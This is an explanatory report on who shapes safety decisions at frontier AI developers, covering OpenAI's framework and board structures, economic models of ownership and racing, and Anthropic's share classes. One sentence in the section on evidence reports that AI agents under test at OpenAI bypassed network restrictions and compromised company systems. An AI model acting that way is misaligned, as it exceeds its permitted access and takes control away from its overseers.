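# How boards, funders, governments and leadership changes affect safety decisions at AI developers

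## Who makes safety decisions at an AI developer

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Before a company releases one, someone inside the company has to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release and what safeguards it needs. Sometimes they must decide earlier whether to train the model at all. Choices like these are safety decisions when they are based on possible harm. So are choices about the rules for which dangers the company tests for and how bad a result has to be before it acts. Many developers publish these rules in a document usually called a safety framework.

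The people who make safety decisions work under a chief executive, who answers to an elected or appointed board of directors. Investors supply money, and governments write laws, buy the products and in some countries own shares. All of them have some influence on safety decisions, though it is hard to tell how much. A new director or a large investor may change what a company does with its models, or may change only who takes part in discussions and how the company talks about safety.

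### One release, from the first tests to the board

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a detailed procedure for safety decisions in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In outline, an internal group makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board can overrule that decision. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the framework remains the foundation of how it handles the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

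The framework covers only very large-scale harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three routes to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. Each route has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens up a new kind of danger, and the safeguards must then be in place during development too. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for that level when it wrote the framework, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

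At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined misuser could get out of it. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.

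If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the harm could still happen, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. Its members are supposed to keep their proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

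All of this is advice, and the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. They can also decide without hearing from the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under OpenAI's framework. They appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the person who applies the thresholds also has the final say on where they are set, unless the board intervenes.

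OpenAI's board oversees safety decisions mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions and require reports. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave the committee express authority to halt a release. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says the committee reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for o1, a model released in 2024, but it doesn't show whether directors influenced the launch.

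Board directors can overrule only the decisions they hear about in time, and much of their information comes from the executives who made those decisions. If the directors do nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. Employees also have a partial check, since they may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and may report suspected breaches of the framework.

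OpenAI's procedure is not standard across the industry. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to describe its governance at length to sell shares to the public in November 2026. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) still found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

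The release decision is also a late point at which to look for influence. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may be the last of hundreds of decisions. Earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make the release close to inevitable by the time the chief executive is formally asked to decide.

### Shares, boards and votes

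A share in a company normally gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Shareholders elect the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. So shareholders do not ordinarily vote on whether to release a model. A shareholder who objects to a release can try to persuade the chief executive, try to replace directors, or sell the shares.

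Boards usually include some independent directors, who have no job at the company, business tie to it or other interest that would bias their oversight. A board's most drastic option is to dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned to the job within days.

Companies can also issue several classes of share with different voting rights, so that founders can sell most of the company and still control it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

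Anthropic has gone further than most developers in separating votes from claims on profits. Its seven founders jointly hold a single share that has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares split the other 49.9%, and the company warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon and Google hold shares with the same claim on profits as the public's but no vote except where the law requires one. Any influence they have on Anthropic's decisions has to come from contracts, computing supply or the prospect of more money.

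Two further arrangements aim to protect a purpose other than profit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors decide how much weight to give each consideration, so a board could reasonably claim to have met this duty whether it released a risky model or held it back.

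The other arrangement is control by a nonprofit, which has no shareholders but can own or control a business that does. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares after a reorganisation in October 2025, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, while Microsoft appoints none despite its slightly larger stake. Anthropic also has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

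Governments can also own shares, directly or through state banks and investment funds, and vote as other shareholders do. Some take a "golden share", a very small stake with special rights such as a board seat or a veto. A government can also pass laws and issue orders, whether or not it owns shares.

### The main developers in late 2026

OpenAI's ownership has changed since those October 2025 figures. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SoftBank paid its part in three instalments in April, July and October. According to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SoftBank's accounts, these payments brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. New shares dilute existing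 holders, so the Foundation and Microsoft probably now own smaller fractions. The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

Anthropic has also raised a great deal from investors, but has spent little of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the total raised at $141 billion, with $131 billion still in hand, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But by Mowshowitz's count, the company has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power.

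Microsoft partly owns OpenAI, competes with it and earns money from it. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI generated $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total.

| Developer | Owner | Who elects the board | Main source of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank (about 13%), other investors and staff | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Investors; subscriptions and other sales |
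| Anthropic | Founders, staff, public shareholders, and partners including Amazon and Google | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' share controls the vote on the other three | Sales of its models; a large unspent reserve from investors |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's shareholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes | Google's advertising and cloud business |
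| Meta | Public shareholders and the founder, Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, who has a majority of the votes | Advertising |
| xAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk, who has most of SpaceX's votes | SpaceX's satellite and launch business; investors |
| Microsoft | Public shareholders | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Software and cloud services, including sales to OpenAI |
| Alibaba (China) | Public shareholders | Shareholders; a partnership of senior managers can nominate a majority of directors | Online retail and cloud services |
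| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (China) | Founders, private investors, local-government funds and public shareholders | Shareholders | Investors; sales of its models |

Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, and he also elects the directors who could overrule him. Musk's position at SpaceX is similar. Either board could legally vote against him, but the directors who did so would keep their seats only if he let them.

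Developers also differ in how they are funded. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba can pay for AI out of businesses that were profitable before it, so no single outside funder can threaten to cut them off. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such older business, and both have raised very large sums from outside. Anthropic's reserve makes it less dependent on its funders for now, though its computing commitments are about six times the size of that reserve. If funders influence safety decisions at any developer, they are more likely to do so at these two.

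### The problem of proof

A director, funder or official has influenced a safety decision if the decision would have been different without them. Evidence of such influence is scarce, partly because developers make these decisions in private. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because companies have to disclose so little. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for major releases, with redactions where it sees a need, but it does not commit to publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the advisers wanted to hold back a released model, and there may be no public trace of a model that the company quietly shelved.

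The table also lists only eight developers, and hardly any two are alike. If Anthropic withholds a model that Meta would have released, the cause could be the trust, the founders' beliefs, the kind of customers each company has, or something particular to that model, and eight cases are too few to tell which.

The greatest difficulty is that the possible causes of a safety decision tend to occur together. Within about a year, OpenAI reorganised its ownership, took in the largest investments in its history and published a new governance document to meet Californian and European rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, over the same period, AI agents being tested at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of its systems and another company's, and that the heads of several leading developers said publicly that progress was too fast. If OpenAI had then delayed a model,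 any of these events could have been the reason.

The *Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. So if OpenAI weakens a safeguard a month after a new investor arrives, it might have done so anyway because of a competitor's release. Safeguards can also tighten without any change in rules or leadership, because a model that crosses the framework's High capability threshold gets stricter treatment. It would be a mistake to credit a recently appointed director with that extra caution.

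The best evidence of who makes safety decisions would be a record showing that a planned decision changed after an identifiable person objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how many decisions they recorded, how many somebody challenged, how many changed after the challenge and how many were stopped. They regard the number changed after a challenge as the most informative. They count an authority to stop a system as "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested that authority.

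A board can change a decision without voting on it, because a chief executive who expects the board to refuse a proposal may never bring it. But a board that would approve anything also leaves no record of refusals. Internal messages, sworn testimony or the accounts of people who were present can sometimes show which kind of board it was, but the public seldom sees them.

Without such records, researchers rely on weaker methods. One is to compare a developer's decisions before and after a dated event, such as a change of chief executive. This can show that the timing fits, but not that the event was the cause. A natural experiment provides stronger evidence because it uses a change that affected some organisations and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. It requires many similar organisations, which older hazardous industries have and frontier AI does not. A new committee, charter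 or board appointment is, on its own, weaker evidence than either, because it shows who could now change a decision but not whether anyone has done so.

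## What economic theory predicts about owners, boards and safety

Outsiders rarely see how a developer reached a safety decision, so people debating who should own or oversee these companies rely heavily on theory. Four economic models address most of the questions in that debate. Only the fourth was written about AI. The other three concern private prisons, nonprofit firms and corporate hierarchies, and their predictions apply to AI developers only where the same conditions hold.

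### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend months fixing a flaw. In this example, with invented figures, releasing now earns an extra $500 million but carries a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The firm would have to pay for a tenth of that harm, and the public would bear the rest. Delaying removes the risk but gives up the extra $500 million.

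| Who decides | Gain from early release | Expected harm they count | Balance | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit-seeking owner | $500 million | $100 million (1% of $10 billion) | +$400 million | Release |
| Director bound to the public interest | $500 million | $1 billion (1% of $100 billion) | −$500 million | Delay |
| The same director, not told of the risk | $500 million | None | +$500 million | Release |
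| The same director, when a rival will cause the same risk anyway | $500 million | None that delay would prevent | +$500 million | Release |

The owner and the fully informed director would both release if the risk were below 0.5% and delay if it were above 5%. Replacing one with the other changes the decision only for risks in between.

Directors of a public benefit corporation probably fall somewhere between the two, since they are legally required to balance profit against other interests. In this example, a director who valued each dollar of harm to outsiders at less than about 44 cents would still release. A government could also get the owner to delay, without replacing anyone, by making the firm liable for more than half of the harm, but only if the firm could pay $50 billion.

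### Cutting what the contract leaves out

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a private firm to do so. The model assumes that no contract can specify every aspect of quality. The prison's manager can put effort into cutting costs, which damages quality, or into improving quality. Whoever owns the prison has the right to approve any change that the contract doesn't cover.

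A private owner can therefore hire cheaper guards without asking anyone. The owner keeps the whole saving while the government bears the loss of quality, so the owner keeps working to cut costs until another dollar's worth of effort would save only a dollar. Society would do better if the owner stopped earlier, when the saving from that extra effort, minus the damage to quality, equals a dollar.

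A public manager needs approval for the same cost cut from an official, who takes the damage into account. But public managers have to share the gains from any good idea, and the official may replace them and keep the idea, so they have less reason to innovate. In the model, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. Public ownership does best when cost cuts do a lot of damage and the weaker incentive to improve quality matters little.

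Like training for prison guards, safety testing at an AI developer costs money, and an outsider would struggle to specify how much is enough. The invented release is a harsher case than the prison because its expected harm is twice the gain, whereas Hart and colleagues assumed that the damage from a cost cut never exceeds the saving. Hiring a professional chief executive doesn't remove the problem, because owners and managers can split the savings and ignore the damage.

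Competition can remove a private firm's incentive to cut quality too far, but only if customers can judge quality for themselves and switch suppliers. The firm then loses money when it cuts too far. An AI developer's customers would notice if a model failed at their work, but they have much less reason to leave over a model that helps somebody else attack strangers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one developer sells a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

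All of this assumes that the public official is honest and wants what society wants. Hart and colleagues also consider officials who take bribes or give jobs to supporters, in which case the choice between state and private ownership depends on which problem is worse. State ownership of an AI developer would be no protection if the officials in charge wanted to release the model early for their own reasons.

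### Owners who cannot take the profit home

A nonprofit's founder can also gain from cutting hidden quality, but gains less than a for-profit owner would. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models a market in which customers pay before delivery and no court can verify the quality of what they receive. A nonprofit's founder can spend the surplus only on perks, such as better offices or shorter hours, which are worth less to the founder than cash. Shoddy work also harms the founder personally, through a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

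A for-profit founder improves quality until the next improvement costs more than it is worth to the founder personally. If a nonprofit founder values a dollar of perks at 50 cents in cash, that founder keeps improving quality until the next improvement costs twice that amount. The nonprofit therefore provides higher quality, even though the two founders have the same character.

In the release example, suppose the founder would give up $250 million to avoid being responsible for the risk. If the founder owns an ordinary company, releasing brings a gain of $400 million, so the founder releases. Under a ban on taking profit, the same $400 million is worth only $200 million to the founder, who therefore delays. A founder with no qualms and no reputation to lose would release in both cases, because the ban can only strengthen a motive for caution that the founder already has.

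Two of the model's other results raise problems for AI developers. The commitment works only if the founder can't convert the firm into a for-profit company after collecting the money, and nonprofit status becomes less attractive as profits grow. OpenAI began as a pure nonprofit, then let investors earn up to a hundred times what they put in. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calculates that this cap came to $1.3 trillion on Microsoft's $13 billion, which is too high to be much of a restraint. The OpenAI Foundation still may not distribute profit, but investors and staff now own most of the shares in the business and may take profit from them.

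The ban may also matter less than the theory implies. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) points to for-profit lenders such as Compartamos and BancoSol, which have widened access to credit in developing countries without such a ban. Their example suggests that other forces can sometimes hold a company to a social purpose.

### Boards that know less than their managers

The director in the second row of the table delays because they know about the risk. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why a board often wouldn't know about it. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

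A manager looks into several possible projects and recommends one. The board can overrule the manager, but finding out about the projects takes time and effort. Some projects would be very bad for the board, so a board that has learned nothing won't pick one itself. It accepts the manager's proposal, provided that their interests overlap enough for the proposal to be worth something to it. The board's expected payoff is:

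E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the board's cost of learning

Here E is the chance that the board becomes informed, and e is the chance that the manager does. B is what the board's favourite project is worth to it. The overlap of interests, α, is the fraction of B that the board can expect from the manager's favourite project. If E is 10% and e is 90%, the board makes its own choice 10% of the time and the manager's choice goes through 81% of the time. In the remaining 9% of cases, neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

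Overload and urgency both lower E, the probability that the principal is informed. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it because they have no time left. A model release under competitive pressure probably gives directors even less time.

More oversight can also backfire in this model. A manager who expects the board to overrule their recommendation has less reason to investigate, and may tell the board less if the manager's and board's interests conflict enough. At an AI developer, executives who expect directors to stop a model might commission fewer tests or pass on fewer results.

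A director who approves releases without seeing the test results may still be acting in the public's interest. Suppose the uninformed director in the example knows that some releases carry the 1% risk and others carry none, but can't tell them apart. A harmless release gains the public $500 million, and a dangerous one loses it $500 million on average. Approving every release is then better for the public than blocking every release, unless more than half are dangerous. Appointing a more conscientious director wouldn't change this, but sending test results to the board without going through management might. So might a rule that nothing is released until the directors have seen the results.

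Rosenbacke and colleagues reach a similar view from the study of institutions. They hold that the people in control need information, authority, independence and time. A new board seat gives its holder authority and perhaps independence, but not information or time.

### Rivals who may release anyway

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also dislike losing to one another, to a degree the paper calls enmity (h here). At h = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

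When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses:

s = μ / (h × n), or full safety if that comes to 1 or more

The formula balances two effects of a small cut in safety. The cut slightly raises a team's chance of winning, which matters more when enmity is high and skill counts for little. It also slightly raises the risk of disaster in the one case out of n where the team would have won anyway, and that case becomes rarer as teams join. With μ and h both set to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. In the two-team case, halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero.

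When two such teams know their capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, partly because the leading team cuts back on safety to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind.

Newer models, in which firms react to each other over time, give somewhat more hopeful results. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. When the firms are level, they pause unless their capabilities are too far beyond what safety research can handle, in which case they race. Pausing becomes easier if the firms give some weight to losses to society, so one way an owner or director could matter is by getting a firm to do so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews recent models and reports that hidden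 capabilities make this kind of restraint harder to sustain. That reverses the effect of information in the 2013 model, presumably because mutual restraint depends on each firm being able to see that the other has slowed down.

The formula from Armstrong and colleagues has no term for profit, so in the model a nonprofit that dreads a rival's victory cuts safety as much as a company chasing a prize. Race models also tend to assume that the competitors are alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists among its limitations that its two players are symmetrical and can't change the rate at which their safety knowledge grows. Such a model can't show whether one developer with an unusual owner would slow the race or simply lose it.

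In the release example, the rival changes the director's answer in the last row of the table because that row assumes that the rival is certain to release and that its model would cause the same harm whatever this firm did. If the rival is only likely to release, the director should release when that likelihood is above 50%. If each model adds a separate 1% risk, the rival makes no difference and the director should still delay. Some of the $500 million may also be sales taken from the rival, which are no gain to the public. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a factual claim that a director can check, and executives have an interest in believing it. OpenAI's framework requires a similar check before the company lowers its own safeguards in response to a rival's release.

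### Convictions and reputation

Founders with strong beliefs about AI risk are hard to fit into the models, because their beliefs can make them either more or less careful. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a conscience makes a founder more careful. In a race, a founder who thinks only their own company can be trusted has high enmity towards the others, which gives them a stronger reason to neglect safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that gave safety a clearer priority, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Both effects could occur in the same people.

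The example also assumes that a director bound to the public interest judges that interest correctly. Fried and Reiter (2026) doubt this in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. OpenAI and Anthropic both raise money from investors who want profit, then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of it to give up. Fried and Reiter found only one earlier case of this arrangement, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when it was a subsidiary of Unilever. They conclude that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. A single case from another industry is weak evidence about AI companies, but it does show that people who are free from investor control can still judge badly.

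A reputation for safety could lead even a profit-seeking owner to delay a release. In the example, that reputation would have to be worth more than $400 million through extra sales, easier hiring or friendlier regulators, which is conceivable for a large developer. But people judge a developer by what they can see, and 99 times out of 100 the risky release would cause no harm and look like good judgement.

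### Whether profit wears the structure down

The models mostly treat the owner's aims as fixed, but a company's aims may change under pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call one version of this "amoral drift". As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts their argument, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company, planning to make more money by running it irresponsibly. Many small shareholders would prefer the company to stay as it is, but each knows that their shares won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Boards anticipate such bids and put profit first to keep their jobs. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a bidder.

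Hart and Zingales suggest defences against hostile takeovers, such as protective charter terms, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of these. For example, Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, so a hostile bidder could not gain a majority by buying everyone else's shares.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that these defences guard against the wrong group, because the strongest pressure for profit at AI developers comes from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who also hold shares. Ordinary shareholders can only sell or complain, but skilled staff can leave together and a supplier of computing power can cut the company off. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied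 its computing power. Three months later, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a ban on profit protects employees because the owner has less reason to cut their pay. But employees whose wealth is in shares lose from the same ban. The chapter presents its account of OpenAI only as speculation, and loyalty to Altman could also explain the employees' threat to quit.

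Its proposed remedies have weaknesses. A company could tie share awards to safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety, and some harms would appear long after the shares had been paid out. It could also borrow on terms that penalize it for abandoning its mission, such as debt that converts into shares if it does, but few investors want to lend on those terms. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who first applied the idea of drift to AI companies, thinks that good corporate governance can help for a while but that "the government should quickly recognize its inevitable role in AI safety".

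One reply to the drift argument is that a company with enough money can afford to be patient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said something close to this on the day the company's shares began trading. He told CNBC that AI now lets the company drive at 200 miles per hour, but it could choose 90 and spend the "surplus" on building the model properly. The surplus he described was speed, but money helps a company slow down. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its listing and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

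The theory supports only part of this reply. If the firm in the example would go bankrupt without the $500 million, even a public-spirited director might approve the release, reasoning that a bankrupt company can't protect anyone. A large reserve removes that reason, but it doesn't change the profit-seeking owner's calculation, because release is still worth $400 million whatever the size of the reserve. Glaeser and Shleifer reach a similar result for gifts. Donations reduce a nonprofit's need for more revenue and so raise the quality of what it produces, but they hardly change what a for-profit firm does. Anthropic's reserves also came from investors, who expect a return on them.

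## What the legal documents allow boards, trusts and founders to do

A director who wants to delay a model needs the legal right to insist on the delay. Company charters, share terms and agreements with regulators determine who has that right. The most important of these documents are the terms of OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation and the papers Anthropic filed a year later to list its shares. They are evidence of who has formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and only indirectly of who decides in practice.

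### OpenAI's terms with California and Delaware

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states have a say in what happens to it. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped that plan after Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, pressed it to. This is a rare documented case of officials changing how an AI developer is run, although the account comes from Jennings's office and the change concerned control of the company, not any particular model.

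Both states then agreed, with conditions, not to object to a revised plan. The California Attorney General (2025) set out its conditions in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware published a shorter list that mostly matches them.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares. As long as it holds them, its board has the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and can also remove them. "Sole" applies only to appointing, which doesn't rule out someone else removing a director too. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. An investor therefore can't gain control of the board just by putting in more money.

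The Foundation's board could choose to give up the special shares. It would have to give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. But the memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected would presumably have to go to court. The memorandum also doesn't specify how the Foundation chooses its own directors, who control the entities below it.

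### When directors may not consider money

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against other interests. OpenAI's terms make an exception for "safety and security issues", on which the Group's directors may consider only the mission and not investors' returns. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

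In the hypothetical release example, this rule would require a Group director to decide as the director bound to the public interest would. The extra $500 million would count only to the extent that it benefited humanity, and a director who knew about the risk should delay the release.

All of this depends on whether a decision counts as a safety and security issue, and neither state's text defines the phrase. Holding back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon surely qualifies. It is less clear whether the phrase covers how much computing power safety researchers get, or a decision to move up a launch to match a competitor's. The Group's directors could treat either as a business matter and weigh investors' returns as usual. Under the memorandum, disputes between California and OpenAI go to a court in San Francisco, which would probably be slow to settle a question about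 an imminent release.

The surrounding paragraphs clarify a little what the mission-only rule covers. They give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversight of both "model development and deployment", which suggests that the rule can apply to decisions about training as well as release. But risks to teenagers appear in a separate paragraph, with a general promise to keep taking measures against them. A lawyer could argue either that this separation puts harm to young users outside the rule or that the paragraph merely adds emphasis.

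The mission also gives directors wide discretion. A director could sincerely believe that people will benefit from having a model sooner, or that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful rivals and needs revenue to do so. That director could then consider profit as a means to the mission. The rule forbids directors to act from a certain motive, and outsiders can rarely prove a director's motive.

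### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board, and the memorandum requires it to remain one. It can order safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI's chief executive has the final say over those thresholds unless the board intervenes, so without this clause executives could object to the committee's orders on the grounds that the model had met the thresholds.

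The committee may also have a stronger power. The Foundation and the Group must sign a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. A power to halt works only if the committee acts, whereas a true approval right would mean that nothing goes ahead until it agrees. An overloaded or poorly informed committee would therefore let a release through if it only had the power to halt, but hold it up if its approval were required. The memorandum doesn't make clear which power the committee has. It describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, but doesn't describe that practice.

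The chair may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and receives whatever safety information the Group's directors receive. These rights keep the chair from knowing less than the other directors, but executives could still tell the whole board too little.

### Directors who sit on both boards

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so if they used the Foundation's power to remove a Group director, they would be dismissing a close colleague or themselves. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the terms better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

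The two states limited the overlap by requiring that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, hold no seat on the Group's board. The committee's other members may sit on both boards, so some of the people who vote on halting a release could also be responsible for the Group's business. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board decides which directors qualify.

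In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the Group's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment fits Delaware's wording, which requires two directors who serve only the Foundation. California's wording requires a "current" Foundation director besides the chair, which could exclude Christiano if it means someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

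OpenAI can't withdraw from the memorandum alone, because ending it requires both sides' written consent, but it could ask for different terms. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI do this if its structure made it harder to list its shares at a reasonable valuation.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has no equivalent agreement with a state. It divides power mainly through its shares, as its S-1 prospectus sets out.

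| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public shareholders and founders, among others | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
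| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote, including on the remaining directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The percentages for Classes A and F apply only to the general vote, not to the election of directors by the trust. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter account of the final prospectus, reports that the general vote fills three of the board's seven seats and the trust fills the other four. The founders can therefore win every general vote and still choose only a minority of the board.

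Class F is unusually durable. New shares can't dilute it, and its 50.1% doesn't depend on how much of the company the founders own. Lichtenberg estimates that they each hold about 240 million Class A shares, which also carry votes and together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but according to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote.

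Founders may also be able to vote some of the shares that they or others give to charity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable agreements among the filed contracts that let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to charitable shareholders.

The founders have to agree among themselves to use Class F. If a majority can't agree, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, leaving the decision to the public and other ordinary holders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Companies have traditionally used this arrangement against hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace all the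 directors at one annual election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Class E shares give employees a vote on certain protections in the company's structure. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they join a rival. The votes may matter a great deal if Mowshowitz is right about what employees can do with them.

### How the trust could stop a release

OpenAI's committee can act directly on a release, but Anthropic's trust can't. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors.

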